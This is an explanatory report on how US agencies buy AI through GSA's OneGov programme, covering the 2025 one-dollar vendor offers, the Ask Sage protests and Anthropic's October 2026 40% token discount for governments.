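# Anthropic's 40% discount for US governments and the competition among AI vendors to supply them, 2025–2026

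## How US agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration

On 27 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced a 40% discount on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), agencies pay for what they use, with no minimum spend. The discount replaced a promotional offer that had priced Claude at one dollar, leaving open how much agencies will pay now and whether a year of nearly free use has made them dependent on a supplier.

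GSA is the federal government's landlord and central purchasing office. It negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, and in September 2026 it said it oversees more than $126 billion in products and services under federal contracts. The agency dates from 1949, when a commission under former president Herbert Hoover laid out its mission. *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that GSA's acting acquisition chief sees the current drive to consolidate purchasing as a return to that mission. Departments had meanwhile kept signing their own contracts, often for the same software.

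### Why GSA created OneGov

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates software prices for the whole government as one buyer. The programme launched on 29 April 2025, according to *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy” to Further Administration’s Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025) by the law firm Wiley, which saw the launch as a first step in carrying out Executive Order 14271 on buying commercial, cost-effective products.

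GSA's main complaint was that different agencies often pay different prices for identical products. It makes this argument in *OneGov IT*, a web page for buyers and vendors, citing spending data and reviews of individual orders but giving no figures. In 2024, on the blog that also carries GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update*, staff gave more detail about one supplier, Microsoft. They described collecting its contracts from the 24 major federal departments and agencies, and finding more than 150 terms worth standardising. They also found that resellers' prices varied substantially for reasons other than the size of the purchase.

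Agencies have historically bought most software through resellers, companies that sell other firms' products to the government through their own federal contracts and often handle logistics, security clearances and installation. When GSA launched OneGov, it proposed to deal with software makers directly, on standard terms and prices. GSA argues that buying directly removes a layer of markup and makes the maker answerable for the price.

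The agency has since issued guidance on what it wants from vendors. The product should already be in broad use, every customer should be eligible for the offer under new or existing contracts, and the discount should match or beat any other available at the time. GSA also asks that offers run until at least 30 September 2027, and ideally until the current administration ends in January 2029. The one-dollar AI offers came before that guidance and lasted roughly a year. The two agreements that GSA reached in autumn 2026, with OpenAI and then Anthropic, run to December 2028 and January 2029 respectively, very close to the ideal.

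The original reasoning applies less well to chatbots than to Microsoft licences, because few agencies can have held large chatbot contracts in early 2025 and there was probably little price variation for GSA to remove. When GSA announced the OpenAI agreement, Laura Stanton, acting head of its purchasing arm, gave a different reason for the AI deals, saying that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. This reason supports cheap trials but doesn't address what should happen after they end.

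GSA also launched OneGov with little published detail. Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) reported that a search for the strategy found nothing beyond the announcement, and that a GSA spokesperson was not ready to answer questions. The vendor criteria and the long list of answers on GSA's site came later and address part of that criticism.

### From a negotiated price to an order

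Well before an agency tries to buy Claude for its staff, the vendor sends GSA a list of products with a proposed discount. GSA reviews the offer and decides whether to open talks. If the talks succeed, GSA and the vendor agree on a price and a set of standard terms. The agreement does not commit any agency to buy.

Announcements of AI deals tend to describe how many people a deal could reach. In September 2026, for example, GSA credited its AI agreements with expanding access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That figure does not measure how many of those employees use the tools or how much their agencies spend.

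The product also needs a place in the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Under *8.402 General*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, these contracts set prices for a given period but not when agencies will order. Each contractor publishes a price list. GSA's contracting officers judge whether a price is fair and reasonable by comparing it with competitors' contracts, past prices and current prices elsewhere, according to GSA's *Reasons to buy through our MAS program*. A Schedule contract lasts five years, and three five-year options can extend it to twenty. A OneGov discount is a short promotion by comparison, and the product can stay in the catalogue at its ordinary price after the discount ends.

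GSA announced on 5 August 2025 that it had added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the catalogue together, and Axios (2025) reported it the same day. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* describes the benefit to customers as pre-negotiated prices and terms that already comply with federal acquisition rules. An agency that buys outside the Schedule has to negotiate prices and compliant terms itself, which can take months.

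Federal buyers now start at GSA's *Buy SI* web page, which lists AI products and their prices. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", and GSA rewrote its pages accordingly, although the heading above the price table still reads "AI". The products did not change. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, and Dickey also found in *AI by any other name* that the legal definitions are unchanged for now. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old wording, so they and the federal price list may use different names for the same product.

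For Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, the page directs buyers to a reseller. Only the search company Perplexity's product has a link to GSA Advantage!, the government's online shop. The programme was meant to deal with makers directly, but GSA describes the use of resellers as an intentional transition period and expects to move more offers to direct contracts over time. The OpenAI agreement already allows orders from the company itself, from resellers and through cloud marketplaces, and Anthropic also sells directly at the discount. The dollar offer for Claude, by contrast, was available only on the reseller Carahsoft's own Schedule contract, according to a Carahsoft purchase guide.

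The agency's own contracting officer then places the order, administers it and closes it out. GSA's *MAS Ordering Quick Reference Guide* explains these steps. GSA tells agencies that competition rules still apply to discounted purchases, so they must obtain quotes and document that vendors had a fair opportunity. It cites FAR subpart 8.4, but that citation is out of date because GSA has moved the ordering procedures into its own acquisition manual. According to National Law Review, the change took effect on 3 November 2025.

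How much competition this produces depends on what the agency asks for. An agency that asks for "an AI assistant" can compare Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini, but one that asks for Claude by name can at best compare sellers of Claude, and the dollar offer had only one. The older FAR text dealt with this partly by requiring agencies that specified a brand to post their requests on eBuy, GSA's electronic system for quotations.

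Agencies face some pressure to buy through GSA. A presidential order on consolidating procurement directs them to central contracts for designated types of common IT, though they still choose the product. The revised FAR created a tier of "required use" contracts, but GSA's *RFO Industry Webinar Part 2* (2025) listed none in that tier as of September 2025. GSA relies on agencies' freedom to choose products when it denies that OneGov creates lock-in, where the cost of leaving keeps a customer with a supplier it would otherwise drop. But an agency that is free to choose may still find it expensive to leave, so this freedom doesn't rule out lock-in.

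State and local governments can buy IT from the same catalogue. According to an archived GSA explainer, section 211 of the E-Government Act of 2002 opened the Schedule's technology contracts to them under the name Cooperative Purchasing. Not all discounts apply to them. The dollar deals covered only federal agencies, while the 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic include states and localities.

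### Security approval

After an agency orders Claude, its security staff must approve the software before employees can use it. They start from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services as secure enough for government data. GSA requires every cloud provider to hold a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one.

FedRAMP has three main levels for unclassified information, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach or an outage would do. Moderate covers data whose loss would cause serious harm, and High covers cases where the harm could be severe or catastrophic, as with some law-enforcement or health systems. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that Claude for Government supported FedRAMP High workloads, which let federal workers use it for sensitive unclassified work.

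Each authorisation level applies to a particular product, so one company's products can have different levels. In October 2026 Anthropic had a High authorisation for Claude for Government, its version for public agencies, while Claude Enterprise, the version it sells to businesses, was still in process for Moderate. GSA's price table lists Claude Enterprise, so an agency with highly sensitive records would need to check which version of Claude it was ordering. The Defense Department grades cloud services on a separate scale of "impact levels", and selected Claude models on Amazon's government cloud are approved at levels 4 and 5.

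An agency can use a FedRAMP-authorised product only after one of its officials grants an authority to operate, a formal decision to accept the remaining risk of running the system there. GSA advises agencies to build on authorities that other agencies have already granted, which saves repeating the work. An agency that changes supplier needs a new decision for the new product. This is part of the switching cost, meaning the money, time and disruption involved in moving to another supplier.

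### What the agency is paying for

Agencies buy access to AI models in two main forms. One is a ready-made chat application, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise, in which employees type questions or upload documents and read the answers. The other is an application programming interface (API), which lets the agency's own software send text to a model and receive text back. A benefits office might use an API to build a tool that summarises each incoming form for a caseworker, who doesn't need to know which company's model wrote the summary.

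An agency can get API access from the model's maker or through a cloud company. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both offer Claude to agencies that build their own tools, and both have FedRAMP High authorisation for it. In October 2026 the 40% discount did not yet apply to purchases through cloud providers, but Anthropic promised to extend it to them in the following months. GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, where agencies can evaluate models for a platform fee plus usage costs.

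Vendors charge agencies in two ways. Under seat-based pricing, an agency pays a fixed fee for each user, regardless of how much that person uses the product. Under usage-based pricing, which GSA calls consumption-based, it pays for the tokens the model processes, both input and output. A token is roughly a short word or part of a word. A long document costs more to process than a short question, and a coding agent that works through thousands of files can use far more tokens than either.

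Vendors normally measure a percentage discount against the list price, the price they publish for all customers. The discount lowers the price per token but does not limit an agency's total spending. For example, at a hypothetical list price of $10 per million tokens, a 40% discount would lower the price to $6, and an agency that used 500 million tokens would pay $3,000 instead of $5,000. If its staff liked the tool and tripled their use, the bill would rise to $9,000, well above the original $5,000.

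Federal AI deals moved towards usage-based pricing in autumn 2026. Private companies had already made the same change. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported OpenAI's switch from a flat fee in September. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) described Anthropic as following OpenAI's lead, and relayed a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that customers find usage-based costs hard to predict.

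The ordering agency pays from its own budget. It can use a government purchase card for small orders, and since May 2024 GSA's rules have let agencies pay upfront for software licences that a vendor delivers over the internet. Upfront payment suits a fixed annual fee. A bill based on token use is harder to budget for, because the total isn't known until the work is done. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their use regularly.

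## The 2025 offers at one dollar or less

In the first round of federal AI deals, between August and November 2025, five companies agreed to supply their AI tools to federal agencies for a dollar or less. The price didn't depend on how many employees signed up, so agencies could easily predict the bill. Microsoft and Amazon made offers in the same months, but theirs depended on products that agencies were already paying for.

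### Five offers in fifteen weeks

OpenAI made the first offer. On 6 August 2025, GSA announced that any participating agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, for $1. According to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), the offer covered the whole executive branch workforce, which excludes Congress and the courts. Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, publicly encouraged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI.

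The $1 price covered a basic version of the product. Agencies had unlimited use of OpenAI's more advanced models only for their first 60 days, according to the terms in Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. After that they needed credits, which Carahsoft sold in packs. It also sold support packages priced by the number of users. GSA and OpenAI had both announced the 60 days as an "additional" period, which readers could easily mistake for extra time after the year ended. Carahsoft set an end date of 30 September 2026 for every customer, so an agency that signed up in June 2026 would have had about four months.

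Anthropic matched the price six days later, on 12 August 2025, when GSA announced that agencies could get up to a year of Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for $1. The offer extended to Congress and the federal courts, subject to their approval and through their own contracts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* contrasted this with OpenAI's offer, which covered only the executive branch. Within that branch, however, Anthropic's offer was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered only civilian agencies. It excluded the Defense Department, the largest federal employer, with which Anthropic had a separate contract.

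Like the ChatGPT offer, Anthropic's $1 offer included less than its announcement implied. GSA's announcement promised access to the company's "frontier models", with updates as new capabilities came out. But the small print of Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a purchase guide for the offer, limits buyers to the Haiku and Sonnet models. It excludes Opus, the most capable of Anthropic's three model lines at the time.

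On 21 August 2025 GSA announced Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency, the first offer below a dollar. The package was broader than the two before it. It combined Google's Gemini models with enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and ready-made agents (programs in which a model works through a task in several steps). Staff could also build their own agents. Google had already cut the federal price of Workspace, its email and documents suite, by 71%, and GSA presented the AI offer as building on that discount.

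The intended duration of Google's offer is less clear. GSA first described it as valid through 2026. TechRepublic's *Google Offers AI Suite to US Government for Less Than 50 Cents* (2025) reported a full year of access, available through 2026, while Carahsoft advertised the price only until 30 September 2026. By August 2026, GSA was listing 12 months and the same September end date as Carahsoft, and it has since moved the end date to February 2027.

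On 25 September 2025 GSA announced an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at $0.42 per organisation for 18 months, until March 2027. Agencies got Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, and help from xAI engineers in deploying them. GSA later defined an organisation as a participating department, agency or bureau, with access for every federal employee in it. The agreement also included an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that met FedRAMP and Defense Department security standards, with more features and higher usage limits. This suggests that the 42-cent product did not meet those standards, and that agencies with sensitive data would have to pay more.

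Perplexity's offer was the last and cheapest. On 19 November 2025 GSA announced Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government at $0.25 per agency for 18 months. It was the first of these offers that agencies could order directly from the maker, as OneGov had intended from the start. Perplexity's service also uses other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so an agency could get some use of three vendors' technology for $0.25. Eighteen months from the announcement would run to May 2027, but GSA lists the offer as ending in March, which may be the deadline for ordering.

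### Microsoft's and Amazon's offers

On 2 September 2025 GSA announced that Microsoft would offer Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs, free for up to 12 months, but only to agencies on the G5 plan. G5 is the fuller and more expensive of Microsoft's two main government licences, with additional security, analytics and telephone features. Agencies on the G3 plan could move up to G5 at a 70% discount on the price difference, but they would then pay more for the underlying software.

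Besides AI, the agreement offered agencies discounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and on security and monitoring tools. Agencies had until September 2026 to opt in, and the lower prices on some products would last up to 36 months. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) limits the offers to federal customers with Enterprise Agreements, the company's large multi-year contracts. Microsoft also waived egress fees, the charges for moving data out of its cloud, under selected government contracts, which makes it cheaper to leave Azure even if the rest of the package ties agencies to Microsoft.

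GSA estimated potential savings of $3.1 billion in the first year, and Microsoft estimated more than $6 billion in value over three years. Both figures cover the whole package, and neither was published with its calculations, so they don't show how much free Copilot was worth.

On 7 August 2025, the day after the OpenAI announcement, GSA said that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, would provide up to $1 billion in credits against future bills through 31 December 2028. Federal civilian agencies share the total. They can use the credits for cloud services, modernising old systems and staff training, and Carahsoft tells buyers that credits also apply to AWS contracts that GSA did not award. GSA promoted the agreement partly as a way to adopt AI, but the agreement sets no price for any AI product. The government's actual savings depend on how much its agencies spend with Amazon.

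The table lists the terms the companies and GSA announced in 2025. It fills gaps in the announcements with details from the resellers' terms and later GSA listings.

| Vendor and date | Price and unit | Length | Products | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 August | $1 per agency | One year | ChatGPT Enterprise, with unlimited advanced models for 60 days | Executive branch |
| Anthropic, 12 August | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, Haiku and Sonnet models only | Civilian executive agencies, Congress, federal courts |
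| Google, 21 August | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026", later listed as 12 months | Gemini for Government, including search, NotebookLM, media generation and agents | All federal agencies |
| xAI, 25 September | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | 18 months | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with engineering help | All federal agencies |
| Perplexity, 19 November | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | Enterprise Pro for Government | All federal agencies |
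| Microsoft, 2 September | Copilot free to G5 customers | Up to 12 months, with discounts on some products for up to 36 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, plus discounts on office, cloud and security software | Federal customers with Enterprise Agreements |
| Amazon, 7 August | Up to $1 billion in credits, shared | To 31 December 2028 | AWS cloud services, modernisation and training | Federal civilian agencies |

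### Whether the vendors were undercutting each other

The five prices fell or held steady with each announcement, as they would in a price war, but the evidence that each company was responding to the one before is weaker than that pattern suggests.

The best documented case is xAI. In the subheading of its announcement, GSA described the Grok offer as having the "lowest price and longest duration to date", so GSA, at least, was comparing the offers and promoting the newest one on that basis. The announcement doesn't show that xAI chose 42 cents to beat Google's 47, although it is hard to think of another reason for such an odd price.

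TechRepublic wrote that Google was "undercutting rivals". Google's price was lower, but GSA's announcement made no comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic, and Gruenbaum stressed that the agreement gave agencies more options. For Perplexity, GSA emphasised the direct contract, and neither GSA nor the company's executives highlighted that the offer was the cheapest so far.

Anthropic matched OpenAI's price, but it was probably negotiating some kind of discount before OpenAI's offer became public. It had already promised federal teams "unique pricing" when it announced that Claude had joined the Schedule, and the six days between the two offers left little time to agree a new price with GSA. Anthropic may then have settled on a dollar because OpenAI had. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* described the company as following in OpenAI's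 footsteps, and Gruenbaum had invited companies to do so. Alternatively, GSA may have proposed the same figure to both.

The differences in price were too small to matter to federal budgets. If 1,000 agencies had taken every offer, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have collected $1,000, Google $470, xAI $420 and Perplexity $250. An agency choosing between them had much more reason to compare the length of the offers, the models included and the security approvals. The later entrants xAI and Perplexity both offered 18 months, compared with OpenAI's original one year.

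### One dollar per agency or per user

GSA's pages are inconsistent about what Anthropic's $1 price covered. In August 2026, GSA's list of OneGov agreements showed Claude at "$1 per User", but showed per-agency prices for OpenAI, Google and Perplexity and a per-organisation price for xAI. Reports from 2025, including MeriTalk's, gave Anthropic's price as $1 per agency.

The primary documents support the 2025 reports. GSA's announcement of 12 August 2025 lists "$1 Per Agency" among its key terms. Carahsoft, the only company selling Claude at that price, described both versions on its offer page as "priced per organization". Later in 2025, the federal Government Accountability Office (GAO) dismissed a protest against the offer without ruling on the protest's substance. GAO described the offer as making Claude available to agencies for $1 for one year.

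The dollar offer appears to have stayed priced per organisation in 2026. GSA took Anthropic off the Schedule on 27 February, after President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology, and put it back after a federal court paused the order on 26 March. GSA said it was restoring Anthropic to the position in effect before the removal and did not mention new prices. Carahsoft then reissued its purchase guide when the dollar offer was extended to 30 September 2026, and the guide still gave the price per organisation. GSA's "per User" listing has the same end date, so the two describe the same offer.

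"Per User" is therefore most likely a mistake on GSA's page. The revised price list in Carahsoft's contract would settle this, but GAO cites the list without quoting the price. An agency with 10,000 Claude users would have owed $10,000 under per-user pricing instead of $1. A million users across the government would have cost $1 million, so Anthropic was charging very little on either reading.

### The Ask Sage protests

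Three days after the Anthropic announcement, Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI software to government, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to stop the dollar offers. GAO audits federal programmes for Congress, but it also hears protests from companies that believe an agency has broken the rules in awarding a contract. Ask Sage had been reaching agencies since September 2024 through Carahsoft's Schedule contract, which also carried the ChatGPT and Claude offers. It competed directly with the vendors making those offers and had an obvious interest in stopping them.

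Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer. His first complaint in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) was that these were "one-year deals with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Ask Sage argued that agencies would build their work around a nearly free product and then have to accept whatever price the vendor set, and that this would weaken later competition.

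Chaillan was right that GSA's releases on the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI offers gave no price for after the promotions ended. Agencies could get some idea from earlier prices, because ChatGPT had been on Carahsoft's contract since June 2024 and Claude since July 2025, before the dollar offers changed the price list. But nobody had committed to returning to those prices, or to any discount from them.

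Ask Sage also argued that the offers broke federal rules on commercial pricing. Chaillan said the rules require the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on an established catalogue or the market. He accepted volume discounts, but said a dollar for unlimited users bore no relation to what any business paid. This objection is harder to assess. GSA usually compares prices with competitors' and past prices, which seems better suited to detecting overcharging than a price near zero.

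The security complaints were stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. Ask Sage said that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal authorisation. Washington Technology confirmed that OpenAI was not then in the FedRAMP marketplace, although the company had said in January that it was working towards approval. Chaillan made the same complaint about both vendors' products and claimed that agencies would have to pay regular fees for secure models. That claim doesn't fit GSA's terms for Anthropic, because the $1 offer included Claude for Government, which supported FedRAMP High work. Ask Sage also argued that neither vendor's product met the export-control rules for defence technology, which would keep the Defense Department and others from using them for much of their work.

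The last complaint was about GSA's decision to put both offers on a large reseller's contract, even though it had created OneGov to deal directly with software makers.

Ask Sage protested the Google agreement about a week after its first two protests, raising largely the same objections (Washington Technology, *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*, 2025).

GSA did not answer Washington Technology's questions about the protests, but it asked GAO to dismiss them on procedural grounds. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA argued that it had awarded no new contract and had only modified the price list of Carahsoft's existing one, which already included Claude. GAO reviews contract awards and generally leaves changes to existing contracts to the agencies that manage them. GSA made the same argument about ChatGPT, and GAO addressed that offer in a parallel decision with the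 same title.

GAO makes an exception when a change exceeds the scope of the original contract, because the contracting agency should then have opened the new work to competition. After GSA asked GAO to dismiss the protest, Ask Sage invoked this exception, arguing that the dollar offers were a "material" expansion of Carahsoft's contract. GAO replied that Ask Sage had no standing to raise the point, because only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract itself can do so, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. GAO accepted that the offers might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but it does not count a supplier's losses as a direct interest.

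On 18 December 2025 GAO dismissed both protests. It did not rule on the pricing rules, the security claims or the risk of lock-in, so it neither approved nor condemned the dollar offers. Neither decision mentions the protest against Google. Under GAO's reasoning, few companies could bring such a case. A rival reseller might have had standing, but resellers can earn money from carrying these products. The AI companies with the most to lose from a giveaway are often suppliers on someone else's contract, as Ask Sage was.

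Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) called the protests the only serious challenges to OneGov. Chaillan responded that the government was using "exploitative loopholes" to avoid competition. He predicted that the deals would waste billions of dollars but gave no calculation.

By then, two vendors not involved in the protests had commented on later prices. Microsoft had promised discounts after Copilot's free year but published no figure for Copilot itself. Perplexity said its agreement included long-term pricing commitments, as Sharma reported in *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI*, but GSA's announcement of the deal contains none. Agencies using ChatGPT or Claude for a dollar did not learn what discount would come next until autumn 2026, more than a year after Ask Sage first complained.

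## Anthropic's October 2026 agreement

On 27 October 2026, GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement under which agencies pay for the tokens they use, at 40% below the normal price, until January 2029. Under the previous offer, agencies could use Claude for a dollar. Any agency that makes substantial use of Claude will now pay far more than that, but the new offer covers models and buyers that the old one excluded.

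### The terms

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) applies the discount to Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. GSA's price table, last updated on 25 November, lists only Claude Enterprise. This is probably shorthand, since *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GSA's news release applied the discount to token use across all Claude models available to the government. Still, Claude Enterprise had not finished its FedRAMP authorisation in October, so an agency that needs Claude for Government has good reason to get the discount confirmed in writing.

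Agencies don't have to commit to a minimum spend, so a department can start with one small team and pay only for what that team uses. Anthropic says this suits tight budgets and long procurement cycles. Neither party announced a bigger discount for bigger customers, but GSA tells buyers that a OneGov price is the starting point and that they may negotiate individual orders. A large department could therefore ask for more than 40% off, though Anthropic doesn't have to agree.

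Agencies can already get the discount from Anthropic or a reseller, but it is due to reach cloud providers only "in the coming months". This delay matters most to agencies that build their own tools, because Anthropic lists a FedRAMP security authorisation for Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds but none for the API bought directly from Anthropic. Some of these agencies may therefore have to wait until the discount reaches those clouds.

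The offer is open to all federal agencies and to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, which together employ far more people than the federal government. OpenAI, which extended its own new offer to state, local and tribal governments, puts the whole US public-sector workforce at about 23 million people, more than six times GSA's count of 3.5 million federal employees. The agreement's terms also include the Defense Department, which the dollar offer excluded, but that may change little for now, since Wilkinson reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in a legal battle when GSA announced the deal.

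Anthropic's announcement doesn't give an end date for the discount. GSA's table lists January 2029, and Constantin, citing the trade publication Nextgov, gives the exact date as 31 January 2029 and the length as 27 months. That implies a start date of 1 November 2026, the day after the dollar offer ended. The OpenAI agreement also lasts 27 months but started a month earlier. The Claude discount expires eleven days after the next president takes office on 20 January 2029. Officials will have to negotiate any successor agreement during the transition or let the discount lapse.

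Anthropic also promised a programme to help agencies put Claude to use, based on what it does for private customers and due to start within weeks. It didn't say what the help will consist of or whether agencies will pay for it.

### From one dollar to a metered bill

The dollar offer was extended twice before it ended. Carahsoft first advertised an end date of 10 August 2026, just under a year after the announcement, and later reissued its purchase guide with a date of 30 September. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA changed the date on its website to 31 October on 17 September. GSA did not immediately respond to Will's request for comment. The new OpenAI agreement had come out the week before, so the extra month probably gave GSA and Anthropic time to finish theirs. The extension left Google's as the only OneGov AI deal still due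 to expire at the end of September, according to *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026).

The extensions gave existing users almost twelve more weeks at the old price but left agencies little time to plan. When the federal financial year began on 1 October, agencies knew that the dollar price would end within weeks but not what would replace it. They then had four days between the announcement and the end of the offer. Agencies could reasonably guess the form of the new price from OpenAI's new terms, but not the percentage.

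| Term | Dollar offer | October 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1 per organisation | 40% off the tokens an agency uses |
| Products | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government, Claude API |
| Models | Haiku and Sonnet base models | All Claude models available to the government |
| Buyers | Civilian executive agencies, Congress, federal courts | Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments |
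| Sellers | Carahsoft only | Anthropic and resellers, with cloud providers to follow |
| End date | 31 October 2026, after two extensions | 31 January 2029 |

An agency that had been paying the nominal fee now needs a budget for Claude. The 40% discount applies to the normal price, which most of these agencies have never paid. If an agency's staff use an amount of Claude that would cost $100,000 a year at the normal price, the agency paid $1 under the dollar offer and pays $60,000 under the new agreement.

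An agency also has to place a new, funded order to keep using Claude after October, with the quotes and paperwork that GSA's ordering rules require. Under Carahsoft's terms, access expired on the same day as the offer, so an agency could not sign up in the last week and get a year at the old price. The cost may be trivial for an office with ten occasional users, but a department that had opened Claude to its whole staff because each extra user cost nothing has to decide who keeps access.

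In return, the agency can choose from more models. The dollar offer excluded Opus, and the phrase "base models" in Carahsoft's guide suggests that some extras were unavailable too. The published terms of the new agreement include no such limit, although GSA's phrase "available to the government" could allow one. More capable models usually cost more per token, so an agency that moves its staff from Sonnet to Opus would probably pay more for the same questions.

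It is less clear whether an agency also pays a fee for each user. OpenAI said it was waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month as well as halving the price of usage. Anthropic said only that agencies "will be able to pay for the usage they consume". The plainest reading is that there is no other charge, but GSA describes the discount as applying to tokens, so it would not reduce a per-user fee if Anthropic charged one.

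### Anthropic's adoption figures

Anthropic said alongside the announcement that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude. It also said that Claude for Government has roughly eight times as many weekly users as in February, and that federal civilian agencies use Claude about 20 times as much as a year earlier.

Government use of Claude has clearly grown a great deal, but it's hard to tell how large it is. The eightfold rise could be from 1,000 users to 8,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. Anthropic didn't define "organisation", which could mean a cabinet department with 100,000 staff or a county office with one subscription. It also didn't say how much governments spend. OpenAI says that more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use it.

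The two growth rates also measure different things. One tracks the number of users of a particular product, and the other tracks "usage" across civilian agencies, which could mean tokens. If so, a few teams running coding agents could account for much of the increase.

The eightfold figure is hard to interpret because it starts in February, and the federal ban on Anthropic's technology came at the end of that month. Anthropic didn't say which week it used. If it counted early in the month, the growth is more impressive, because the company had to win back whatever it lost in March. If it counted in the last days, some agencies might already have switched Claude off, and part of the rise would be recovery. Anthropic also made Claude for Government generally available only on 30 September, so the figure may include a few weeks of new customers who could not easily have bought the product before.

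The 20-fold figure starts from about October 2025, two months after the $1 offer began, when few agencies can have made much use of it, and a low base makes a large multiple easier to reach. Almost all of the growth in both figures also happened while federal agencies could get Claude for $1, so the figures are weak evidence of what agencies will buy at 60% of the normal price. The same figures for spring 2027 would be much more informative.

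Anthropic's case studies describe what some of the heavier users do. In the most detailed one, Utah gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 34 developers in 10 state agencies. After four weeks, 71% of them, or about 24 people, reported having saved at least 20 hours. That would be a large gain, at least an eighth of a full-time month, but the developers estimated it themselves and Anthropic mentions no comparison group. In two other examples, a state developer moved nearly 900 API methods to a new framework in two days, a job scheduled for a month, and a federal security team used Claude Mythos to find and patch a serious flaw that human testers had missed the month before. Anthropic doesn't name either agency, so outsiders can't easily check these accounts.

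Nearly all the examples involve code or security, and few involve the drafting and summarising that most office staff would do with a chatbot. Coding agents use many tokens, so the agencies Anthropic presents as successes are likely to be among those whose bills rise most under the new pricing, though they may also benefit most.

### California's half-price deal

Four months before the GSA agreement, California obtained a discount that sounds better. On 29 June 2026, the state announced that state agencies, cities and counties could buy Claude at half price (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies*, 2026). The deal includes free staff training, technical assistance, and advice from Anthropic's developers on how to fit Claude into an agency's work.

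Departments order through a new state portal for shared technology services, where Claude was the first AI productivity tool on offer. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) makes much the same case for the deal as GSA does for OneGov. The Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services were already using Claude to scan and patch state software, the Department of Motor Vehicles to cut waiting times, and the health care department for internal work on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Developers had also used Claude to help build Poppy, the state's own AI assistant for its employees.

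California negotiated while Anthropic's federal business looked uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*, noted that the federal government was then treating the company as a supply-chain risk, which may have strengthened the state's bargaining position. California is also Anthropic's home state, and Kate Jensen, the company's head of Americas, spoke of "a real responsibility" to it. Another large state might not have got the same terms.

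California's 50% discount comes off the price per seat, while GSA's 40% comes off tokens. Which is better depends on how much each employee uses Claude and on whether a seat includes that use, and neither the governor's office nor the Department of Technology explained what a seat includes. The national offer is therefore not necessarily worse than the one California obtained alone, and it may still meet GSA's own guidance, in which the agency asks vendors to match or beat any other discount available at the time.

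The table below uses invented figures, not Anthropic's prices, to show how much this matters. It assumes a normal seat price of $20 a month, a light user whose tokens would cost $5 a month at the normal price, and a heavy user whose tokens would cost $100.

| Arrangement | Light user, per month | Heavy user, per month |
|---|---|---|
| California, if tokens cost extra at the normal price | $15 | $110 |
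| California, if the seat covers all use | $10 | $10 |
| GSA, if there is no seat fee | $3 | $60 |
| GSA, if agencies also pay the full seat fee | $23 | $80 |

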